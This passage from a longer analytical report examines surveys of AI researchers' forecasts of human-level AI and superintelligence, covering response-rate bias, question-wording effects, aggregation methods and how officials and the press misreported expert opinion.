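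However, these readers chose to answer questions about AI's future just after reading an article about AI, so they weren't a representative sample of the public. The site's readers are also mostly young, and 85% of them have a degree. The people who answered may have been enthusiasts, much like the AGI attendees, whose median of 2040 was almost the same as theirs. The comparison shows that specialists were more cautious than interested amateurs, but not whether they were more cautious than people in general, so it is only weak evidence against the theory.

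### Where respondents had studied

The largest difference within any of the surveys was geographical. In the 2016 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046) for those who had studied in Asia and within 74 years (by 2090) for those who had studied in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The regional gap remained after Grace and colleagues adjusted for sex, seniority, citations and how they had asked the question. Neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected HLMI.

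The two groups agreed about a nearby and fairly specific goal but disagreed widely about distant ones. Both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years. The Asian-educated respondents expected machines to be able to do retail sales in 10 years and every occupation in 104, while the North Americans expected 20 and 169 years.

Grace and colleagues did not explain the gap. Where people live may not be the reason, since many of their Asian-educated respondents worked or studied elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classified people by where they lived in 2018 and found that, after the same adjustments, residents of Asia gave somewhat later dates than residents of North America on all five forecasting questions. But in the 2022 and 2023 follow-ups to the 2016 survey, which again grouped people by where they took their first degree, Asian-educated respondents again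 gave earlier dates. In 2023, their date for HLMI was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined.

This gap probably did little to bias the 2016 average. People who had studied in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of a sample of non-respondents, while people who had studied in North America made up 25.4% and 22.1%, respectively. Correcting the mix would make the average forecast about a year earlier. But the gap could have badly misled anyone who learned what experts thought by talking to a few of them. An American official whose contacts had all studied in the United States would have heard dates around 2092, a Chinese official whose contacts had all studied in China would have heard dates around 2044, and both could have honestly reported that experts agreed.

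### The dispute over low response rates

Nearly 80% of the researchers invited to take the 2016 survey did not answer, and 85% did not in 2023. Most of the published criticism concerns the 2023 survey, in which the median respondent put the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. The criticism also applies to the 2016 survey, because Grace led both and many of the questions were the same.

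Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers such emails from strangers. She suspected that those who answered were more junior or keen to be heard, and complained that the surveyors had left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to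 do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Grace replied in 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that 15% was an ordinary response rate for a survey of this size. An earlier analysis of 199 surveys had found a median of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This fairly answers the charge that the survey was unusually poor. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so it doesn't show that the people who answered were typical.

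Comparing respondents with non-respondents gives better evidence. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

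Mitchell was therefore right that senior people answered less often. The same was true in 2016, when respondents had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years earlier and non-respondents 11.1 years earlier. But this probably had little effect on the results. In 2023, 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The largest difference was among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% of whom did. Seniority made no significant difference to the predicted dates for HLMI in either survey.

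The other imbalances also seem to have had small effects. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. The shortage of respondents in Asia made the HLMI forecast slightly too late, by less than a year if the 11-year gap applies to researchers there.

None of these checks can detect the bias that Dreyfus and Dietterich represent. Researchers of the same age, sex, region and citation count may still differ in whether they find the questions worth answering, and public records don't show this. AI Impacts relied on indirect evidence instead. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects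 of smarter-than-human machines. In 2022, the team had also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of MIRI, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have answered out of a strong interest in AI risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, while those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. An excess of worried researchers could therefore have raised the average, but it doesn't explain the median of 5%.

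People who refuse to take part on principle are a harder problem. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts thought it possible but unlikely that such objectors made up about 10% of non-respondents, and said that even then the effect on the results would be small.

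Suppose that a tenth of non-respondents in 2023 were objectors who would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and that the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered. The share of researchers giving it at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, which is still a majority. The majority would disappear if objectors made up about one in six non-respondents, the same proportion as among the twelve who explained themselves. Twelve people are far too few to show whether one in ten or one in six is closer to the truth.

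The same assumption makes the 2016 survey's dates noticeably later. If a tenth of its non-respondents thought HLMI would never arrive, the corrected forecast would reach 50% only when the respondents' own forecast reached about 54%, which would be some years after 2061.

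## How much did the answers depend on the wording?

The 2016 survey's forecast dates may have been a few years too early because some sceptics didn't take part, but the wording of the questions changed the dates by decades. Grace and colleagues could measure the effect of wording because they gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups.

Half of the people who answered about HLMI gave the number of years until it reached a given probability, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their median answer for 40 years was 30%, not 50%. These answers can be compared directly only because of a typing error, which, according to AI Impacts, made the form ask about 40 years for HLMI instead of the 50 years it used for everything else.

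The table gives the median answers for HLMI and for the occupations that a separate group of respondents considered.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 10 years (fixed years) | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
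| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The wording affected answers more when respondents thought an event was further away. The two groups, who were asked in different ways, both gave a 50% chance that truck drivers' work would be automated within ten years. For surgeons, one group gave a 50% chance within 30 years and the other within 50. For AI researchers, one group gave a 50% chance within 50 years and the other gave 10%.

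The framing also affected answers about the 32 milestones. By the medians that AI Impacts published, respondents who named a year thought 28 of the 32 were at least as likely as not within ten years, while those who gave probabilities thought so of only 16. The headline figure of 20 comes from combining the two groups. Many of the medians were exactly ten years or 50%, so a small shift in opinion would have changed these counts. But some differences between the groups were large. Respondents who named a year expected an even chance of a good high-school history essay within seven years, while those who gave probabilities expected an even chance within 20 years.

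Later surveys found the same effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2019, people who named a year gave 57% shorter waits for HLMI than people who gave probabilities. When the analysis included both the wording and respondents' backgrounds, only the wording significantly predicted their dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from one framing and 34 from the other. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) illustrates the size of the effect with the 2023 answers about retail salespeople. People who gave probabilities typically saw an even chance by 2043, but about 85% of those who named a year gave that date or an earlier one.

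Nobody has established why this happens. Part of the reason may be that asking for the year of a 50% chance assumes there will be such a year, while asking for a probability lets doubters enter 0%. The difference also affects comparisons between surveys. The Oxford poll and the surveys of 2017 and 2018 asked respondents to name years for HLMI or its equivalent, so their dates are probably earlier than an average over both framings would have been.

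### Every task and every occupation

Replacing "every task" with "every occupation" made an even larger difference. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was a thousand times lower for full automation of labour than for HLMI. That ratio is imprecise because only 97 people answered about full automation, split between the two framings, and few people can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance. But the table shows a wide gap over longer periods too.

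Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It could come earlier only if the tasks machines still couldn't do were not part of any job. Yet respondents expected HLMI to arrive before machines could replace workers in one occupation, AI research.

Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years between the HLMI and full-automation dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and wrote that they did not know why. They noted that, unlike the HLMI question, the full-automation question came at the end of a series about particular jobs and did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

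The assumption about disruption cannot explain much. Suppose respondents gave full automation the same 10% chance within 20 years that they gave HLMI, provided nothing disrupted science. Their overall estimate would then be at least 10% multiplied by the probability of no disruption. It could be as low as 0.01% only if they thought a major disruption was at least 99.9% likely.

The series of jobs is a more likely explanation. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave it a median of 100 years. Next, they gave a median of 90 years for all occupations, which would have to include the one they had just named. They seem to have largely carried over the date for the hardest job they could think of. Someone asked about "every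 task" may never have had a particular hard job in mind.

Scott Alexander suggested a related explanation in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He thought AI researchers might have predicted such a late date for automating their own job because they knew in detail what it involved, while they pictured writing a bestseller only vaguely. If he was right, people predict later dates when they think concretely about the work, but those dates aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who thinks hard about one occupation that seems difficult to automate may correct a careless guess, or may overlook ways around the difficulty.

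The surveyors also tried a third approach that used neither wording, asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area in the 2023 survey would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that Grace and colleagues got for HLMI that year and far from the 93 for full automation. However, reaching human level in most research areas would not necessarily mean reaching it at every task.

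### Different definitions of human-level AI

The Oxford poll's respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The closest equivalent from 2016, the median among people who named a year, is 2057. AI had made good progress in between, so the 17-year later estimate surprised people at the time. The surveyors had changed the definition of HLMI from "most human professions" to "every task", which may partly explain the difference.

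The older definition was also vague. Müller and Bostrom wrote that in hindsight they might have specified what they meant by "most", and whether they were counting professions or the people in them. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and do clerical work might cover a large share of workers but only a small share of professions.

No one gave the Oxford and 2016 definitions to random halves of the same group, so the evidence is indirect. The best comes from the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, where the median wait was 17.5 years longer for a single system able to do 99% of paid tasks than for one able to do 90%. This is almost exactly the difference in median wait between the Oxford and 2016 surveys.

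The 2019 survey points the same way. People returning from the 2016 survey, who were still given the "every task" definition, gave a date 16 years later than new respondents, whose definition set a lower bar. But the two groups were made up of different people, which could explain some of the gap. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, only 14% of the returning respondents had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not return, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates.

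Walsh's 2017 survey seems to count against this explanation, though less strongly than if he had asked about HLMI first. He used the Oxford definition, and AI specialists still gave 2061. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports that respondents judged 70 occupations before they reached the HLMI question. If thinking about particular jobs pushed back the dates for full automation in 2016, it may have done the same here. It can't have done so for everyone, since the non-experts filled in the same form and gave 2039.

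The answers also depended on who was surveyed, which Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, thought was a more likely explanation than the definition. Without the AGI conferences, the Oxford poll's median would have been between 2048 and 2050, which accounts for about half of the 17 years. The stricter definition could easily account for the other half, or for even more if researchers had become more optimistic between the two surveys and the new definition hid the change. The later date in 2016 is therefore not good evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic.

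Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows was too coarse to detect differences of this kind. According to AI Impacts, it offered one answer option for all dates more than 25 years away, so even the gap between HLMI and full automation would not have shown up in the results.

### From individual answers to a single date

Wording affects respondents' answers, but surveyors then have to combine hundreds of those answers into one forecast. Grace and colleagues did this in three steps.

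They first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, choosing the curve that minimised the squared gaps between its probabilities and the person's. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points.

Then, for each future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that HLMI exists by year $t$, and there are $N$ people, the aggregate forecast is

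$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t).$$

Finally, they read off the year in which this average reached 50%, which was 45 years away.

Averaging gives a lot of influence to people who assign high probabilities to early years. If five people's curves give 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 99% for some year, the mean is 35% but the median is 10%.

The most striking number in the 2016 survey, a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, came from a minority who thought HLMI quite likely to arrive early, and was not the typical respondent's view. Respondents who named a year for a 10% chance gave a median of 15 years, and those who gave a probability for the next ten years gave a median of only 1%. These medians suggest that fewer than half of experts saw at least a 10% chance within ten years, although Alexander wrote that half did.

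Adamczewski tested how much these choices matter by reanalysing the 2023 answers. Some of the fitted curves matched the answers poorly. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that passed through every point, the aggregate forecast hardly changed.

Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a larger effect. It gave lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, so the forecast looked more confident. The difference was greatest for full automation, where one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near one. Adamczewski preferred the median for convenience and had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

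His most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight. Together with his other changes, this produced a 50% chance by 2073. The original method, in his calculation, gave 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation. He argued that readers will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

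The case for pooling is reasonable, but the 2073 date depends on weighting the two wordings equally, and a reader who sees only that date won't learn that changing the wording can move it by decades. Adamczewski also recommended showing how much respondents disagreed, which is more informative. For 2048, the middle half of his pooled forecasts ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance.

The 50% date depends much less on how the answers are summarised than on which question was asked. The three ways of summarising the 2016 answers about HLMI give dates within four years of each other, while asking about full automation instead moves the date by 77 years.

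### Two true sentences from one survey

A writer who wanted human-level AI to sound near could have reported the 2016 survey like this:

> Machine-learning researchers see a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025.

A writer who wanted it to sound remote could have used the same survey:

The typical machine-learning researcher sees a 3% chance that machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2066.

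Both sentences fairly report a published result, but together they seem to say that researchers thought the event more likely within nine years than within fifty. The first gives the mean answer to the "every task" question across both framings. The second gives the median answer to the "every occupation" question among only the people who gave probabilities. A writer could create much of this contrast for HLMI alone by replacing the average 10% chance within nine years with the median 1% chance within ten.

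### Did researchers have a forecast to report?

Alexander concluded on Slate Star Codex that the gap between the two dates "makes it hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this." On this reading, most respondents had no date in mind before the survey and made one up on the spot, based largely on how the question was worded. Adamczewski acknowledged in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Grace and colleagues also count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts.

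They also suggest, more hopefully, that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor. This works when people's errors cancel out. But an error that comes from the wording affects everyone who sees that wording, so adding respondents does not remove it. Averaging over several wordings helps only if some lead people to give dates that are too early and others dates that are too late. With two framings and two descriptions of the event, nobody can tell whether the truth lies between the resulting answers.

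The sceptical reading is therefore better supported for the date of HLMI. "2061" fairly summarises what respondents wrote, but their answers depended too much on the wording of the question to show that most of them held a stable belief about the date.

Other parts of the answers depended less on the wording. In both framings, respondents expected machines to replace truck drivers first, then retail salespeople, then surgeons, then AI researchers. The dates for the first two were also nearly the same in both. Asking the same question again can also reveal a change of opinion, even if the dates are unreliable, because the wording should distort both sets of answers in a similar way.

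## Did governments, scholars and the press report expert opinion accurately?

Researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI could shift by decades depending on how the question was worded, so an accurate report had to say which question they had answered. Most of the well-known reports did not. They also tended to present a middle answer as a consensus, or an opinion about when AI would arrive as an opinion about whether it was dangerous.

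### The White House report

In the main text of its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council attributed the view that general AI was at least decades away to "the private-sector expert community", and said its own technology committee agreed. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote more precisely that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. They didn't say whose view this was, but the previous sentence begins "Experts forecast", so many readers probably took it for expert opinion too.

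The council cited no survey in the footnote to its consensus claim. It instead described wide disagreement, writing that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". The year 2030 was 14 years after the report came out, which is not "at least decades". The council also gave examples of past over-optimism, including Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years to come true.

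The claim probably rested on conversations. In 2016 officials held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended, and collected 161 written comments. The council reported that leading researchers saw "no clear path toward General AI". By "private-sector" it seems to have meant experts outside the federal government rather than only those at companies, because it used the same adjective for the organisations that had co-hosted the workshops, which were four universities, the AAAI and a consortium of computing researchers.

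The surveys are a better test of the officials' "very unlikely". The table gives median answers, counted in years from 2016. Only some respondents gave a probability for 20 years. For the others, the last column is a rough estimate from a straight line between the 10% and 50% points.

| Who answered, and about what | Wait for a 10% chance | Wait for a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
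| Oxford poll, everyone: most professions | 6 years | 24 years | about 40% |
| Oxford poll, most-cited authors: most professions | 8 years | 34 years | about 30% |
| 2016 researcher survey, people who named years: every task | 15 years | 40 years | about 20% |
| 2016 researcher survey, people who gave probabilities: every task | – | – | 10% |
| 2016 researcher survey, people who gave probabilities: every occupation | – | – | 0.01% |

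Holdren and Smith's statement fits the 2016 researcher survey, at least among people who gave probabilities, since a 10% chance can fairly be called very unlikely. It does not fit the 40% chance from the Oxford poll. They could not have seen the survey's results, which came out in 2017, but the council did cite the Oxford poll. Sixteen pages after its consensus claim, it correctly reported that half of the poll's respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the end of Holdren and Smith's 20-year period. It dealt with the conflict by calling the poll's predictions "highly uncertain".

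Different definitions explain some of the gap. The council's general AI had to match a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That is harder than doing most professions, the Oxford poll's standard for HLMI, but easier than the 2016 survey's "every task", which included physical work. A respondent to the Oxford poll could have put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 50% and the chance of the council's version by then much lower.

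The council also wrote that 80% of the Oxford respondents believed human-level AI would eventually be achieved. That figure is not in the paper by Müller and Bostrom. The paper does report that 16.5% of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, and that 17.8% said no method would ever contribute to it. Subtracting either from 100% gives a little over 80%, but neither question asked whether HLMI would eventually arrive. Someone who thinks the chance will never reach 90% may still think it will reach 80%.

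The council's "decades" was a fair summary of the middle of expert opinion in 2016, but its own footnote should have made it clear to the council that "consensus" and "at least" were not accurate. The error may have had little effect on policy. The council concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because it thought the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. That argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, unless it arrives very soon.

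### What the learned societies told the White House

Two of the written comments, both of which MIRI excerpted, contain consensus claims. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, told the White House that "most experts agree" superintelligence "is decades away and might never be realized". This was probably the most accurate consensus claim of the year. In the fellows poll of March 2016, 92.5% of respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Koenig also claimed a majority rather than a consensus, and allowed for those who thought it would never happen.

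Stephen Smith's comment for the AAAI is harder to judge. He wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "the prospects" of superintelligent AI as Bostrom had described it. In the poll that the AAAI had sent its fellows a few months earlier, three-quarters of those who answered thought people would achieve superintelligence one day. The poll contradicts Smith's claim if he meant that researchers doubted superintelligence would ever come, but supports it if he meant that they doubted it would come soon.

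Both societies had an interest in calming the public, because earlier excitement about AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, which researchers call "AI winters". Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, suggested in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) that some researchers dismissed superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. Yoshua Bengio openly gave a similar reason in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, complaining of "fear-mongering" that could turn away investors and students. Koenig's comment shows that a society with such an interest can still be right, but its statements can't replace a survey.

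Another influential document of 2016 presented its panel's own judgement and did not claim to speak for the field. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project to track the effects of AI, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, that September. Its panel of 17, which included Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Most researchers probably agreed, since none of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. But the word "imminent" limited the finding to the near future, so it did not cover whether AI might be a threat in 2050.

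### A poll about timing and a headline about danger

Etzioni published the fellows poll in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, three weeks before the White House report. The headline was "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and according to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed it was a threat. But the poll's only question was when superintelligence would arrive.

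Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and reported that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was that far off or would never arrive. He inferred from these answers about timing that they did not see it as a threat. None of the fellows had told him this, though some may well have reasoned the same way.

In their reply, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell asked whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They gave Russell himself as an example. He had been warning about advanced AI for years, but the article counted him among the experts who saw no threat because he had ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom would have been counted there too, since he had written that the median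 dates in his own survey gave too little probability to later arrival. The poll therefore could not distinguish the people who worried most about superintelligence from those who thought the subject absurd.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls were compatible on timing, but their evidence on danger was weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors in the Oxford poll saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives only the group's average, 21%, so readers can't use it to check the claim, though the claim is plausible. Only 29 of those authors had answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

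They also joked that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." That headline has the same fault as his actual one. Three-quarters of the fellows had chosen a period in which they expected superintelligence to arrive, which does not mean they thought it inevitable.

Both headlines later changed. When AI Impacts looked at the two articles in November 2019, Etzioni's was called "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The reply, whose title in another version begins "Yes, We Are Worried", had become "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". The fellows poll could not support either headline.

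Better evidence already existed, though nobody outside the survey team had seen it. The 2016 researcher survey, which closed in June, had asked about an argument of Russell's that highly advanced AI might be dangerous because its goals could differ from human values. Scott Alexander listed the answers on Slate Star Codex the following year:

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Share |
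|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| An important problem | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of these researchers thought the problem was at least moderately important, so Etzioni's claim that experts saw no threat was wrong, or at best very misleading. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, so the survey would have supported a claim that few experts thought the danger was urgent.

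That seems to have been close to his own position. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. In his published response to Dafoe and Russell, dated 2 November 2016, he apologised for printing an anonymous fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He added that the White House report had eased his concern about the media. He did not answer the objection that his poll had never asked about danger.

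Other outlets repeated his reading of the poll. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* answered the question in its title with "Not much", citing the 92% who had put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable future. A week after Etzioni's response, Nature World News (2016) reported that "more than 60 percent" of respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. This understated Etzioni's result, apparently because the site counted the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" but not the quarter who chose "never".

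### How people summarised the Oxford poll

Müller and Bostrom overstated their results too. They told readers to take the results with "some grains of salt" and stressed that they had wanted to measure perceptions, not make reliable predictions. Yet in the next paragraph they wrote that "the experts think that superintelligence is likely" within a few decades and that it could well be bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough to study its effects.

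The second half of that sentence is fair, since respondents gave a bad outcome an average probability of 31%. The first half is doubtful even if the respondents were typical experts. The poll's medians were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone who held both views would see a 37.5% chance (0.5 × 0.75) that both would happen, with superintelligence arriving by 2070. HLMI might also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly, which could raise the chance of superintelligence by 2070 to about half. Even that is too low to call "likely", and 2070 was more than five decades away.

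For the most-cited authors, the same calculation gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080, based on an even chance of HLMI by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it. Later arrivals would again add something, but the total would probably stay below half. Multiplying medians is crude, because the people who expected HLMI early may also have expected superintelligence to follow quickly. Still, "the experts think that superintelligence is likely" does not follow from the answers of the poll's most eminent group.

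Luke Muehlhauser's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) was one of the more careful summaries, although he had a reason to exaggerate. He was then executive director of MIRI and was calling for more research on the risks of advanced AI, which is the kind MIRI does. He reported only the answers of the most-cited authors, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%. The average for the whole poll was 18%. He also pointed out that the most-cited group's most probable outcome was "on balance good", at 40%. He warned that AI scientists were not experts in long-term forecasting and had a mixed record at best, and he urged readers to doubt confident claims that HLMI was either near or far away.

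Muehlhauser still made two mistakes. He didn't mention that only 29 of the 100 authors had replied. And he wrote that AI scientists "expect" superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, when this group's median probability of that happening within 30 years was only 50%.

Alexander made a different error in 2015, when he reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that "75% believe" superintelligence will follow within 30 years of human-level AI. The 75% was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share who believed it. If every respondent had given a probability of 45%, Alexander's wording would have been "45% believe", even though nobody would have thought superintelligence more likely than not. The White House report was more accurate on the equivalent point for HLMI, since it gave both the share of people and the probability they had in mind.

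A date close to the poll's still circulated long after newer surveys had replaced the poll. Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House of Lords on 3 February 2026 that "most experts predict" AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). No survey of the 2010s found that most experts' predictions fell within a five-year window. The claim most likely comes from a median of around 2040. Someone who hears only the median can easily assume that most answers were close to it.

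### What the press said on behalf of "real" researchers

In 2014 and 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates said publicly that they were worried about advanced AI. None of them worked in the field, and several journalists responded by asking people who did. Alexander collected some of the results. A Popular Science article said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". An article on the news site Fusion relied on Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about what "actual AI researchers" thought quoted, according to Alexander, the same few sceptics as everyone else.

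These articles accurately reported what their interviewees thought. Ng and Yann LeCun were leading researchers, and both considered superintelligence too remote to worry about. The mistake was to generalise from a few interviews to a whole profession. Reporters on a deadline usually call well-known experts who have already spoken on the subject, so different reporters may interview the same few people.

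For *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?*, Illing (2018) put the title question to 17 people and published their individual answers on the news site Vox. One said that "we should take seriously the possibility that things could go radically wrong", while Andy Nealen, a computer scientist at New York University, was "much more excited and vigilant than anxious and concerned". Answers from 17 selected people, some of them physicists and social scientists, can't show how common either view was, but readers would have learned that both existed.

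Some claims about the field were easier to check than claims about researchers' opinions. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI". Baum pointed out that a recent survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university, and that DeepMind and OpenAI openly described AGI as their goal.

When the results of the 2016 researcher survey came out in 2017, reporters could cite figures from hundreds of researchers instead of relying on interviews. Most readers saw only a single date from the survey. Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex was unusually thorough. He gave the dates for both "every task" and "every occupation", and called the first "a bit misleading" on its own. He also reported that some respondents were practically certain that machines would outperform people at every task by 2035, while others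 put the chance at 20% or less even by 2100.

Alexander used that spread to answer a claim he said he had heard many times, that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. He said a few dozen of the researchers surveyed thought it was certain by then. Even without them, the claim was badly wrong, because the typical respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% within 20 years, and so at least 10% by 2050.

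Even this account contains a slip. Alexander's list of long-run outcomes gives "more or less neutral" 40%, but the published median was 20%. His five figures add up to 100%, as one person's probabilities should. The published medians add up to 80%, which is possible because each was taken separately.

### Statements that experts did not agree

In January 2017, researchers and others met at Asilomar in California for a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They drew up principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported. The nineteenth begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

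The surveys support them. The principle concerns what AI will ever be able to do, and the surveys' best guide to opinion on that is the share of people who answered "never". They were always a minority, but they included a quarter of the AAAI fellows who replied and about two-fifths of the voters at the 2006 anniversary conference, which is too many to ignore.

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum made the broader claim that there was "rather little consensus" of any kind among experts, who disagreed substantially about whether superintelligence was possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be to test. He contrasted this with climate science, where researchers agree on the basics and campaigners try to convince the public that they don't. He thought nobody needed to spread false information about a consensus on superintelligence, because there was hardly any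 consensus to attack. He did not consider the opposite problem, that officials and journalists had already announced a consensus that the surveys did not show.

Baum was right that experts disagreed about dates and dangers, but "rather little consensus" overstates their disagreement about the near future. Not one of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. In the 2016 researcher survey, respondents who gave probabilities typically put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 1%, although a minority thought it much more likely. A writer in 2016 could accurately have said that nearly all the fellows polled expected no superintelligence by 2026. The House of Commons committee's phrase, "continuing debate", was accurate for the longer term but also left out this near-term agreement.

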